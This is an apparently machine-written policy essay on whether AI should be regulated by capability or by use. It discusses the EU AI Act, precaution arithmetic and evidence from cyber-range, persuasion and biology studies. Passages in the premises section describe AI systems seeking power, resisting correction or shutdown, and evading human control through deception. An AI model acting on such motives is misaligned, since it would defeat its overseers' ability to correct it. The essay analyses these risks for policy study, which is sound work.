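# Should capability decide how AI is regulated? Strong and superintelligent AI as a risk class

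## Sorting AI by use and sorting it by capability

Laws on artificial intelligence usually divide systems into classes and require testing, documentation or human oversight for the classes that lawmakers consider more dangerous. Most of these laws sort systems by use, meaning what a system is for and the setting in which people apply it. Others argue that the law should sort systems by what they can do, so that a highly capable AI would count as high-risk whatever its developer or users intend.

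Sorting AI by use and sorting it by capability can place the heavier duties on different systems. A benefits office might use a simple program that only scores welfare claims and approves or refuses them based on the score. A competent programmer could have written it twenty years ago. By contrast, a general model might write software, draft contracts and answer questions about virology, and its developer might release it without assigning it any purpose. Sorting by use would place the heavier duties on the welfare program, because its decisions determine whether people can pay their rent, while sorting by capability would place them on the general model, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with it.

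### Risk, and what a tier does

People who would sort AI by use and people who would sort it by capability both appeal to risk. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*, official online text). The definition doesn't say how to combine the two, though people often multiply them.

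Suppose the benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year and the program wrongly refuses 2% of them. Those 2,000 wrong refusals are almost certain to happen, and each is grave for one household. Nobody can do the same calculation for the general model, because the chance that it helps someone cause a catastrophe is unknown. But the harm could be far larger than 2,000 lost benefit payments. So two people can accept the same definition of risk and still disagree about which system is riskier.

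Legislators address this with risk tiers, which are legal or policy categories that fix in advance which duties apply to the systems in them. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) describes the Act's risk levels as thresholds, each of which triggers a specific subset of rules. It explains that the Act needs these levels because its definition of an AI system is so broad that it covers many harmless applications, and imposing mandatory requirements on all of them would be disproportionate.

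Sorting AI systems into tiers saves regulators from estimating each system's risk separately, but the tiers have to rely on a feature that is visible before any harm occurs, such as purpose or capability, and either can mislead. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argued that the fixed categories in the 2023 draft of the Act can produce rules that are too strict or too soft for what a given system does. They would rather assess concrete scenarios, as climate researchers do, by considering the hazard together with who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how others respond. They were criticising a scheme based mainly on areas of application, but their objection applies at least as strongly to one based on capability, because capability indicates something about the hazard but very little about exposure or vulnerability.

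### The EU's four levels and the intended purpose

The best-known use-based scheme is the pyramid the European Commission uses to explain the AI Act. At the top are practices with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring of citizens, which the Act bans. High-risk systems come next. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), a provider may sell these systems only after a conformity assessment. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, carry transparency duties. All other systems are minimal-risk and have no mandatory requirements. Novelli and colleagues give spam filters and video games as examples.

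The idea is older than the Act. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024), a comparison of ways to classify AI, traces it to Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which in 2018 called for sorting use cases on a scale from no regulation to a complete ban.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act has four risk levels, the count most people know. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) counts three, leaving out limited risk. Gasiola also leaves out that level, because the transparency duties apply alongside the other rules and so apply to high-risk chatbots too. He then adds a level for systems that work in a sensitive area without posing a significant risk.

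Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires a third party to check, such as a medical device or a machine. It can also be high-risk if its purpose falls within one of the eight sensitive areas in the Act's Annex III. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* lists them: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Public benefits fall under essential services, so the welfare program is a high-risk system.

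The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, however simple or sophisticated it is, and a program that scores claimants from their personal data will ordinarily be profiling them. Its provider must then run a risk management system, meet data quality criteria, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

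Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The article also defines "performance" relative to that purpose, as the system's ability to achieve it. The same approach applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether an agent is high-risk "depends on its application domain, not its architecture".

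Sorting AI by use has several advantages. A system's purpose is usually known before the system goes on sale, and a regulator can find it in the documents without testing anything. Systems that do the same job and affect the same people get the same treatment, whatever technology they use. The Commission can also extend the list when a new use turns out to be as risky as those already on it.

### Models that had no purpose to declare

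The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes it as sorting uses of AI into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. The proposal had no separate category for general-purpose models. Over the next two years, these models became the most widely discussed AI products in the world, and a classification based on uses became harder to apply.

In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) described the difficulty of classifying general-purpose AI by use while the EU AI Act was still in draft. Regulators can assign a system with a fixed purpose to a risk class based on that purpose, but a general-purpose system has no particular purpose, and people can use it for an indeterminate number of ends, some harmless and some not. The trade journal CEE Legal Matters traces the problem to EU product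 safety law, from which the Act took the notion of intended purpose. The intended purpose of ChatGPT is much harder to state than that of a toy or a lift.

It also doesn't help much if the developer declares a purpose, because the model may still be able to do much more. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The game's makers had tailored the model to one purpose, but players found that with the right prompts they could use it for quite different things and draw on everything GPT-3 could do.

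A use-based law may not apply until someone downstream decides how to use the model. The Act partly works this way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. But this company did not train the model and may know little about its weaknesses, while the developer, who knows most about them, could have no obligations under the high-risk rules.

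As the drafters tried to define general-purpose AI, they were pulled from purpose towards capability. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, described a general-purpose system as one that "is intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" such as image recognition or translation. That definition still depended on intention. It was also very broad. Uuk and colleagues thought it might cover methods as simple as linear regression, and they cite a survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. Outside experts proposed alternatives based mostly on what a system can do, such as perform a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for.

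The final text reflects the experts' position. Article 3 now describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the definition no longer depends on intention. The most capable of these models fall under extra rules on "systemic risk". The 2024 Act, which the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended, is therefore a use-based law with a capability-based part added.

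### What "capability" covers

People who want to classify AI by capability often have several properties in mind at once. Capability level is how well a system performs, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can perform competently. Autonomy is how far it acts over many steps without human direction or approval.

A system can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. A chess engine plays better than any human but can do nothing else, so it combines extreme capability with almost no generality. It is a narrow system, meaning one that is competent at only a single task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. The welfare program is also narrow, but its performance is mediocre. It may refuse claims all day without an official's approval, but it has little autonomy because each decision is a single step. Generality counts only the tasks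 a system performs competently. A crude autocomplete tool could in principle write a whole technical report, as Uuk and colleagues remark, but it would write it badly.

Lawyers and policy writers tend to use "strong AI" to mean AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. The philosopher John Searle, however, used the term in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Policy writing sometimes comes close to his meaning. *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for helping benefit-risk assessment* (2021), which uses weak and strong AI as categories in a risk matrix, describes strong AI partly as systems that think exactly as humans do. A regulator can at least try to test how well a system performs, but would have great trouble checking whether it thinks exactly as humans do.

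Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks, though bills and researchers define it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow-purpose and general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what strong AI means here) and superintelligence, and argues that developers should not build AGI or superintelligence.

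A law can classify AI models or AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions and perhaps tools. GPT-3 was a model and AI Dungeon was a system. One model can be part of thousands of systems with different purposes, so it is most natural to apply rules about use to systems and rules about capability to models. Both sets of rules can apply at once. Under recital 97 of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into a system and sells it has the duties for models as well as those for systems.

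Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large quantities. Training compute is an input and does not directly measure ability. Legislators like it because a developer can count the operations before anyone has tested what the model can do.

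### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The view that capability should decide how AI is regulated comes in a strong and a weak form (these terms describe the claim, not the AI). In the strong form, capability alone sets a system's tier. In the weak form, high capability is enough to put a system in a high tier, but its use can also put it there. Much of the argument about this view goes wrong because critics attack one form while supporters defend the other.

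Write *C* for the tier that a system's capability would earn and *U* for the tier that its use would earn. A purely use-based law assigns *U*. The strong form assigns *C*. The weak form assigns whichever is higher, max(*C*, *U*). Applied to the two systems from the beginning, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Welfare-scoring program | Capable model with no purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Use alone (*U*) | High | Not high until someone gives it a high-risk use |
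| Capability alone (*C*), the strong form | Low | High |
| The higher of the two, the weak form | High | High |

The strong form is easy to challenge. It requires that capability track risk so closely that use adds nothing, so a single crude program with grave effects counts against it. The welfare program does not count against the weak form, which depends on whether very capable models, as a class, are dangerous enough to justify heavy duties before anyone knows what they are for. If many of them are not, the weak form burdens harmless work for no gain. A legislator can soften that burden with a rebuttable presumption, a rule that puts a capable model in the high tier unless its developer shows that it does not belong there. The weak form also needs some way of measuring capability, which a purely use-based law can do without.

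No legal scholar appears to have proposed making weak, strong and superintelligent AI three risk classes in law. *“弱强超”AI的仿人理路及风控演化研究*, a Chinese article from 2024, divides AI into weak, strong and super, and recommends different risk controls for each. Weak AI would have simple controls. Strong AI would have an integrated set that holds it to normal human standards of thought and conduct. Super AI would have a means of rational intervention when things go wrong. The article presents these as principles for developing and using AI, and attaches no legal duties to the three levels.

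The closest legal parallel is Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* (2022), first published in 2012, which attaches legal consequences to capability. A level A system responds to queries and commands using internal datasets and needs no permit. A level B system also draws on external data, and its permit is optional. A level C system also operates with minimal human intervention, and its permit may become mandatory. The levels describe features such as data sources and independence from people, and do not compare the system with human ability. A welfare program that works only from the benefits office's own records would probably be level A and need no permit, which is the result that makes the strong form hard to accept.

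Other proposals differ in how far they would still regulate AI by use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, recommends tiers based on the capabilities needed for AGI. The Center for AI Policy, in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case*, concedes that regulating by use made sense while nearly all AI was narrow, and suggests that a central regulator scale the regulatory burden with indicators of a model's capability. *Design of a Quality Management System based on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports a call to add general-purpose systems to the Act's existing high-risk class. Generality alone would then qualify a system as high-risk, and the uses listed in Annex III would stay in that class. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, make the broadest legal argument of this kind. They want the law to address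 AI as a technology as well as its particular applications, because of the range of harms that could follow as its abilities grow.

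## The argument that risk rises with capability

Whether high capability should be enough to put a system in a high tier depends on an argument with five premises. Different writers stress different ones, but together they run like this:

1. Greater capability raises the worst harm that a system can do or help someone do.
2. Nobody can list a general system's uses in advance, so its intended purpose doesn't limit the risk.
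3. Autonomy removes human checks.
4. People will find it harder to correct a system that is more capable than they are, and many goals would give the system a reason to resist correction.
5. Some of the harms are irreversible, so regulators can't learn from failure.

Supporters conclude that a regulator should treat a very capable system as high-risk before anyone knows what it is for.

### Testing the premises

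If one model can do everything another can and more, the worst harm a person could do with it is at least as great. Whether it is greater depends on what the extra abilities are. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives four examples of abilities that might be dangerous enough to regulate: letting a non-expert design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm, and evading human control through deception. Getting better at chess brings a system no closer to any of these. Risk therefore rises with ability in dangerous fields, and only loosely with capability overall. The two are linked because developers train general models on very broad collections of text and code, which produces ability in many fields at once. For example, a model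 that improves at debugging software also becomes more useful for finding weaknesses to attack.

Generality raises a separate problem, because a general model has no fixed purpose from which an inspector could work out how it might hurt people. Anderljung and colleagues add that even developers may not know what the model can do, since dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. Their proposal therefore covers models that *could* have dangerous abilities as well as models that do. A model could thus do more harm than its intended purpose suggests, although most unintended uses surely aren't dangerous. A critic can reply that a model has far fewer ways to contribute to a catastrophe than it has uses, so a regulator could test for those few and leave everything else alone.

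Autonomy matters because people catch many mistakes between steps. An official who approves each letter an AI agent drafts can stop a bad one, while an official who reads a weekly summary of 500 letters finds out after it has arrived. But autonomy depends partly on whoever deploys the system. The same model can run with approval at every step in one office and with none in another, so this premise supports rules on deployment about as well as rules on models. Approval at every step tends to weaken over time, because reviewers start to approve without reading and firms that drop the practice work faster.

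The premise about correction involves problems of both competence and motive. On competence, Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. Sometimes they could, because checking work is often easier than doing it. A mathematician can verify a proof she would never have found, though a ten-year plan for a national economy is much harder to check.

An AI system might have a motive to seek power because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money or control over widely useful technology. The system would also do worse at its goal if someone switched it off or rewrote the goal. This reasoning applies only to systems that plan using a model of the world good enough to reveal the benefit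 of power, and whose goals extend far enough into the future for that benefit to arrive. A model that answers one question and stops may meet neither condition, while an agent that runs a business for a year might meet both. Greater capability makes such planning more likely, but it doesn't by itself give a system long-term goals.

Anderljung and colleagues think it is unclear whether models will develop both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users, but they call it rash to dismiss the possibility. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and questions the later step, that humans would then lose theirs. They might not, for instance if several systems with different owners kept one another in check.

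If AI can cause irreversible harm, as the argument assumes, the usual way of regulating dangerous products might fail, because regulators normally learn from accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards that figure partly because they have decades of flights and crashes to study. If an accident is a catastrophe from which society can't recover, regulators learn from it too late. Publishing a model can also be irreversible, since the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

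Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (an American free-market think tank), is more optimistic. In *Rules for Robots*, he presumes that early signs of trouble would come before an AI apocalypse. If he is right, regulators could learn from smaller failures, provided that the large failure resembled them.

### From the worst harm to the expected harm

If all five premises hold, they support the claim that the worst possible harm is greater for more capable systems. They don't yet show that expected harm is higher. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, and a system capable of greater harm can be less likely to cause it.

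For deliberate misuse, expected harm depends on how many people have access to the system, how many of them want to do harm, how often their attempts get past society's defences, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Capability raises the damage and probably the success rate. But if a model can do ten times the damage and only a hundredth as many would-be attackers can reach it, its expected harm is a tenth as high, other things being equal. For harm that no person intends, the system's own tendencies take the place of a human motive. A very capable system that does not tend to deceive or gather resources may be less dangerous than a weaker one that does.

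Defences can greatly reduce the risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In cybersecurity, automated tools that anyone could download have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Defenders adopted the same tools and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites.

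Even if capability is only one of several factors, Koessler and colleagues defend something close to a capability-based legal tier on practical grounds. In principle, they say, a company should decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. But because estimates of such risks are still highly unreliable, they recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on those capabilities when deciding what to build or release. This argument assumes less than the five premises do, since it requires only that capability be the best measurable proxy for risk now available. It also supports limits on particular dangerous capabilities better than it supports a tier for capability in general.

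### Deciding when nobody knows the probabilities

Regulators in some industries can put a number on the risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Regulators have no comparable estimates for advanced AI. "High-risk by default" is a rule for making decisions without them. A regulator who adopts it accepts heavy duties on some harmless models to avoid placing light duties on a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues reason this way when they call it prudent to assume that next-generation models could be capable enough to warrant regulation.

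A simple inequality shows when such precaution pays. Let *p* be the probability that a model would cause a catastrophe if the regulator did nothing, *L* the loss if it did, and *C* the cost of the precaution. If the precaution always works, it pays on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, the duties cost $50 million for one model and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The break-even probability is $50 million divided by $100 billion, which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The regulator only needs to know whether *p* is above or below that. If the law covers 20 such models a year, the duties cost $1 billion a year and, at the break-even point, remove roughly a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion.

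The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Testing and safeguards rarely prevent a harm entirely, and if they stop only a quarter of catastrophes, the break-even probability rises to 0.2%. The cost also has to include what people lose when a useful model arrives late or not at all. If the precaution were a long delay that cost society $5 billion, the break-even probability would be 5%, and far fewer people believe that a given model is that likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument can therefore justify compulsory testing without justifying a ban.

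The inequality fails when someone treats *L* as unlimited, as people sometimes do when the catastrophe is human extinction. Aguirre puts the world's yearly economic output at $100 trillion. For a loss of that size, the break-even probability for a $50 million precaution is already one in two million. As *L* grows without limit, the break-even probability falls to zero. Every precaution is then justified, whatever its cost and however unlikely the catastrophe, so a regulator can no longer use the inequality to choose between an expensive precaution and a cheap one.

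Precautions can also backfire. Broughel warns that a pause or ban might hold back well-intentioned developers and give rogue states or criminals the upper hand. Let *p* be the probability that the precaution prevents a catastrophe and *q* the probability that it causes one. The precaution is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*. If *L* is unlimited, *C* no longer matters and the precaution is worthwhile only if *p* is larger than *q*. Nobody knows how to estimate these two small probabilities, so even assuming an unlimited loss doesn't reliably favour precaution.

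### The dispute over precaution

Broughel calls the argument from unlimited losses "Pascal's mugging", in which someone defends a precaution, whatever its price, because it makes human extinction very slightly less likely. In such cases, he would rather set aside the cost-benefit calculation and ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution would work. If advocates can provide both, he accepts that heavy spending may be justified.

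He also objects that the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both carry risks. His example is golden rice, engineered to produce beta-carotene and so reduce vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, he says, regulatory setbacks delayed it by as much as ten years, and he blames the delay for countless deaths in poor countries. In terms of the inequality, the regulators left those deaths out of *C*.

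Broughel is closer to the advocates of precaution than this suggests. He accepts strict oversight when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues worry about almost the same thing. They disagree mostly about how likely the harm must be and who has to prove it. Broughel wants the advocates of regulation to supply the evidence first. That is sensible for most products, but it works badly if a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the danger.

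Broughel also argues that regulators should start from resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harms, rather than from prevention. He sets out eight scenarios for AGI. Resilience is the better strategy in four, either strategy might be better in the other four, and prevention never clearly wins. But this count shows very little, because the four scenarios that favour resilience are ones where prevention can't help by assumption. In those, AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or no policy could achieve the desired outcome. He leaves open the four scenarios that people argue about, in which AGI is dangerous and regulation might help.

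Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger case for resilience, which they define more broadly as society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification must be. A law that made capable models high-risk by default would have the first two features, but not the third if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way.

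They also doubt that restrictions on AI would work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, but it was at least partly enforceable because weapons require hard-to-obtain enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict openly published models and eventually license releases. They compare this with the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

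These are good arguments against trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, but weaker ones against a risk tier that requires testing, documentation and safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary tests before release fairly low on their scale of extraordinary interventions, and think that good tests could give defenders more time to prepare. They also concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government's record on these is underwhelming. A regulator who expects that record to continue has some reason to want precautions on the models as well.

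### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan make the more basic objection that capability is the wrong thing to worry about. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis of their widely read essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a long causal chain connects an increase in capability to an effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and intelligence is only loosely related to it.

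An AI model that passes the bar exam can't necessarily practise law. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology*, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. To practise, the model would also need to be reliable, clients would have to trust it and courts would have to let it appear. Many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, a notion they consider incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. They also think people can control AI by limiting what it has access to and monitoring what it does, without first making sure that it has the right goals.

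If they are right, the premises about autonomy and correction are much weaker, and a legislator should concentrate on where and how people deploy AI, which is much closer to regulating by use. But their argument about slow change applies mainly to the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption before causing harm. Their argument about misuse relies on the balance between attack and defence, which can change quickly when a new ability appears. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also describes plans for an early warning system that would detect when AI agents cross capability thresholds. It describes those thresholds as necessary for large effects on the world, though not always sufficient. This is compatible with the limited claim that capability raises the maximum possible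 harm.

Aguirre answers the point about power by arguing that autonomy turns capability into power. In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it*, he argues that a tool gives power to its user, but that AI will do this less as it becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous. The limits outside the system hold only while people maintain them, and companies have commercial reasons to hand over passwords, budgets and authority to a system that works faster than their staff. Aguirre also counts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, among those who warn that AI which is smarter than humans, general and autonomous would at the very least upend society and might cause human extinction. Their agreement makes the concern harder to dismiss, but computer scientists have no special authority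 on whether people would give up the external limits, which is a question about institutions.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the thesis but rejects the half about safety. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his argument, AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, which sets it apart from earlier technologies and justifies keeping some products off the market. Thompson adds that if AI could rapidly improve AI, the first country to get there might gain a lasting advantage. But accepting that AI is abnormal doesn't settle the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, yet suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that slowing down one's own defences would be especially dangerous with a technology this unusual.

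### Whether a stronger system can be a safer one

Some abilities that make a model more capable can also make it safer. A model that understands instructions better makes fewer mistakes carrying them out, and may be better at recognising a request for help with a crime. Researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what people want. If alignment improves faster than capability, a newer model could be capable of worse harm than the one it replaces but do less harm on average.

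Aguirre accepts part of this. He wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and people's control over it keeps pace with its abilities. Developers could even build a general and powerful system out of several components that people can monitor, none of them close to AGI. But he thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A perfectly obedient superhuman system could still concentrate power in the company that owned it, or lead a rival state to consider war.

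Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats limits on capability as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, along with progress in safety techniques and the ability to evaluate risk. This gives a legislator a reason to prefer a rebuttable presumption to a fixed tier. Under a fixed tier based on capability alone, a developer that made its model much safer would have the same duties as one that hadn't. Under a presumption, the safer developer could argue for lighter duties, but only with evidence that its safeguards work, and a regulator that can't yet estimate the risk reliably would have trouble judging that evidence.

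## Evidence on whether more capable systems are more dangerous

A more capable system could be more dangerous because it is able to do more harm, or because it more often does harm that nobody asked for. Researchers test these separately. They measure ability by telling a model to do something harmful in a safe setting, usually with its safeguards switched off, and seeing whether it succeeds. They measure behaviour by giving the model a legitimate goal and seeing whether it does something forbidden along the way. The results can differ, because a model that can do harm when told to may not do it otherwise.

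### Attacks on simulated networks

The clearest evidence on ability comes from cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps each model completes, so it can compare even models that never reach the end.

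In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

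With only ten attempts per model, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. These networks also had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that weren't cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never finished. This difference is much too large to be luck. Successful runs also became cheaper, with a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

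Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was there to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. These caveats limit what the range can show about real companies, but they matter less for comparing models, since Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed.

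The gain was smaller in a security firm's tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra did better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

General-purpose models have quickly become better at attacking networks from one generation to the next. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. It is harder to show that general capability caused the improvement, because developers may also have trained the newer models more heavily on programming and security work, and comparing finished models can't separate the two causes. This may not matter much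 to a legislator as long as the two continue to increase together.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

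The AI models changed opinions more than every group of people did, by 8.2 points over the ordinary workers, 5.9 over the canvassers and 4.6 over the elite debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

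The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. A much less capable model can also write long, fast replies full of claims, so this risk may not rise very steeply with general capability.

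The experiments were designed to compare AI with people, and they mostly pool the results of several models. They therefore show that AI has passed a human benchmark, but not how much more persuasive a more capable model would be. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. Repeated conversations might make the change last, but the experiments didn't test this.

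### Help with laboratory work

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial that measured what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience who spent eight weeks on tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

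In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But a trial with nine successes can detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without.

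AISI found a larger effect on planning, an earlier stage of the work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. AISI also reports that models had far surpassed biologists with PhDs on written questions. These results are compatible with the trial's. Models seem to be excellent at answering questions about biology and very helpful to novices writing a plan, but only modestly helpful to novices doing the lab work. A regulator who looked only at the question scores would overestimate the danger.

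The trial ran from June to August 2025, and models have improved considerably since then, so its main result is weak evidence about the models a regulator would face in late 2026. The gap between question scores and laboratory results may last longer, because laboratory work is partly a manual skill, but it could narrow as models get better at interpreting photographs and correcting a beginner's mistakes.

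### Correlations across many models

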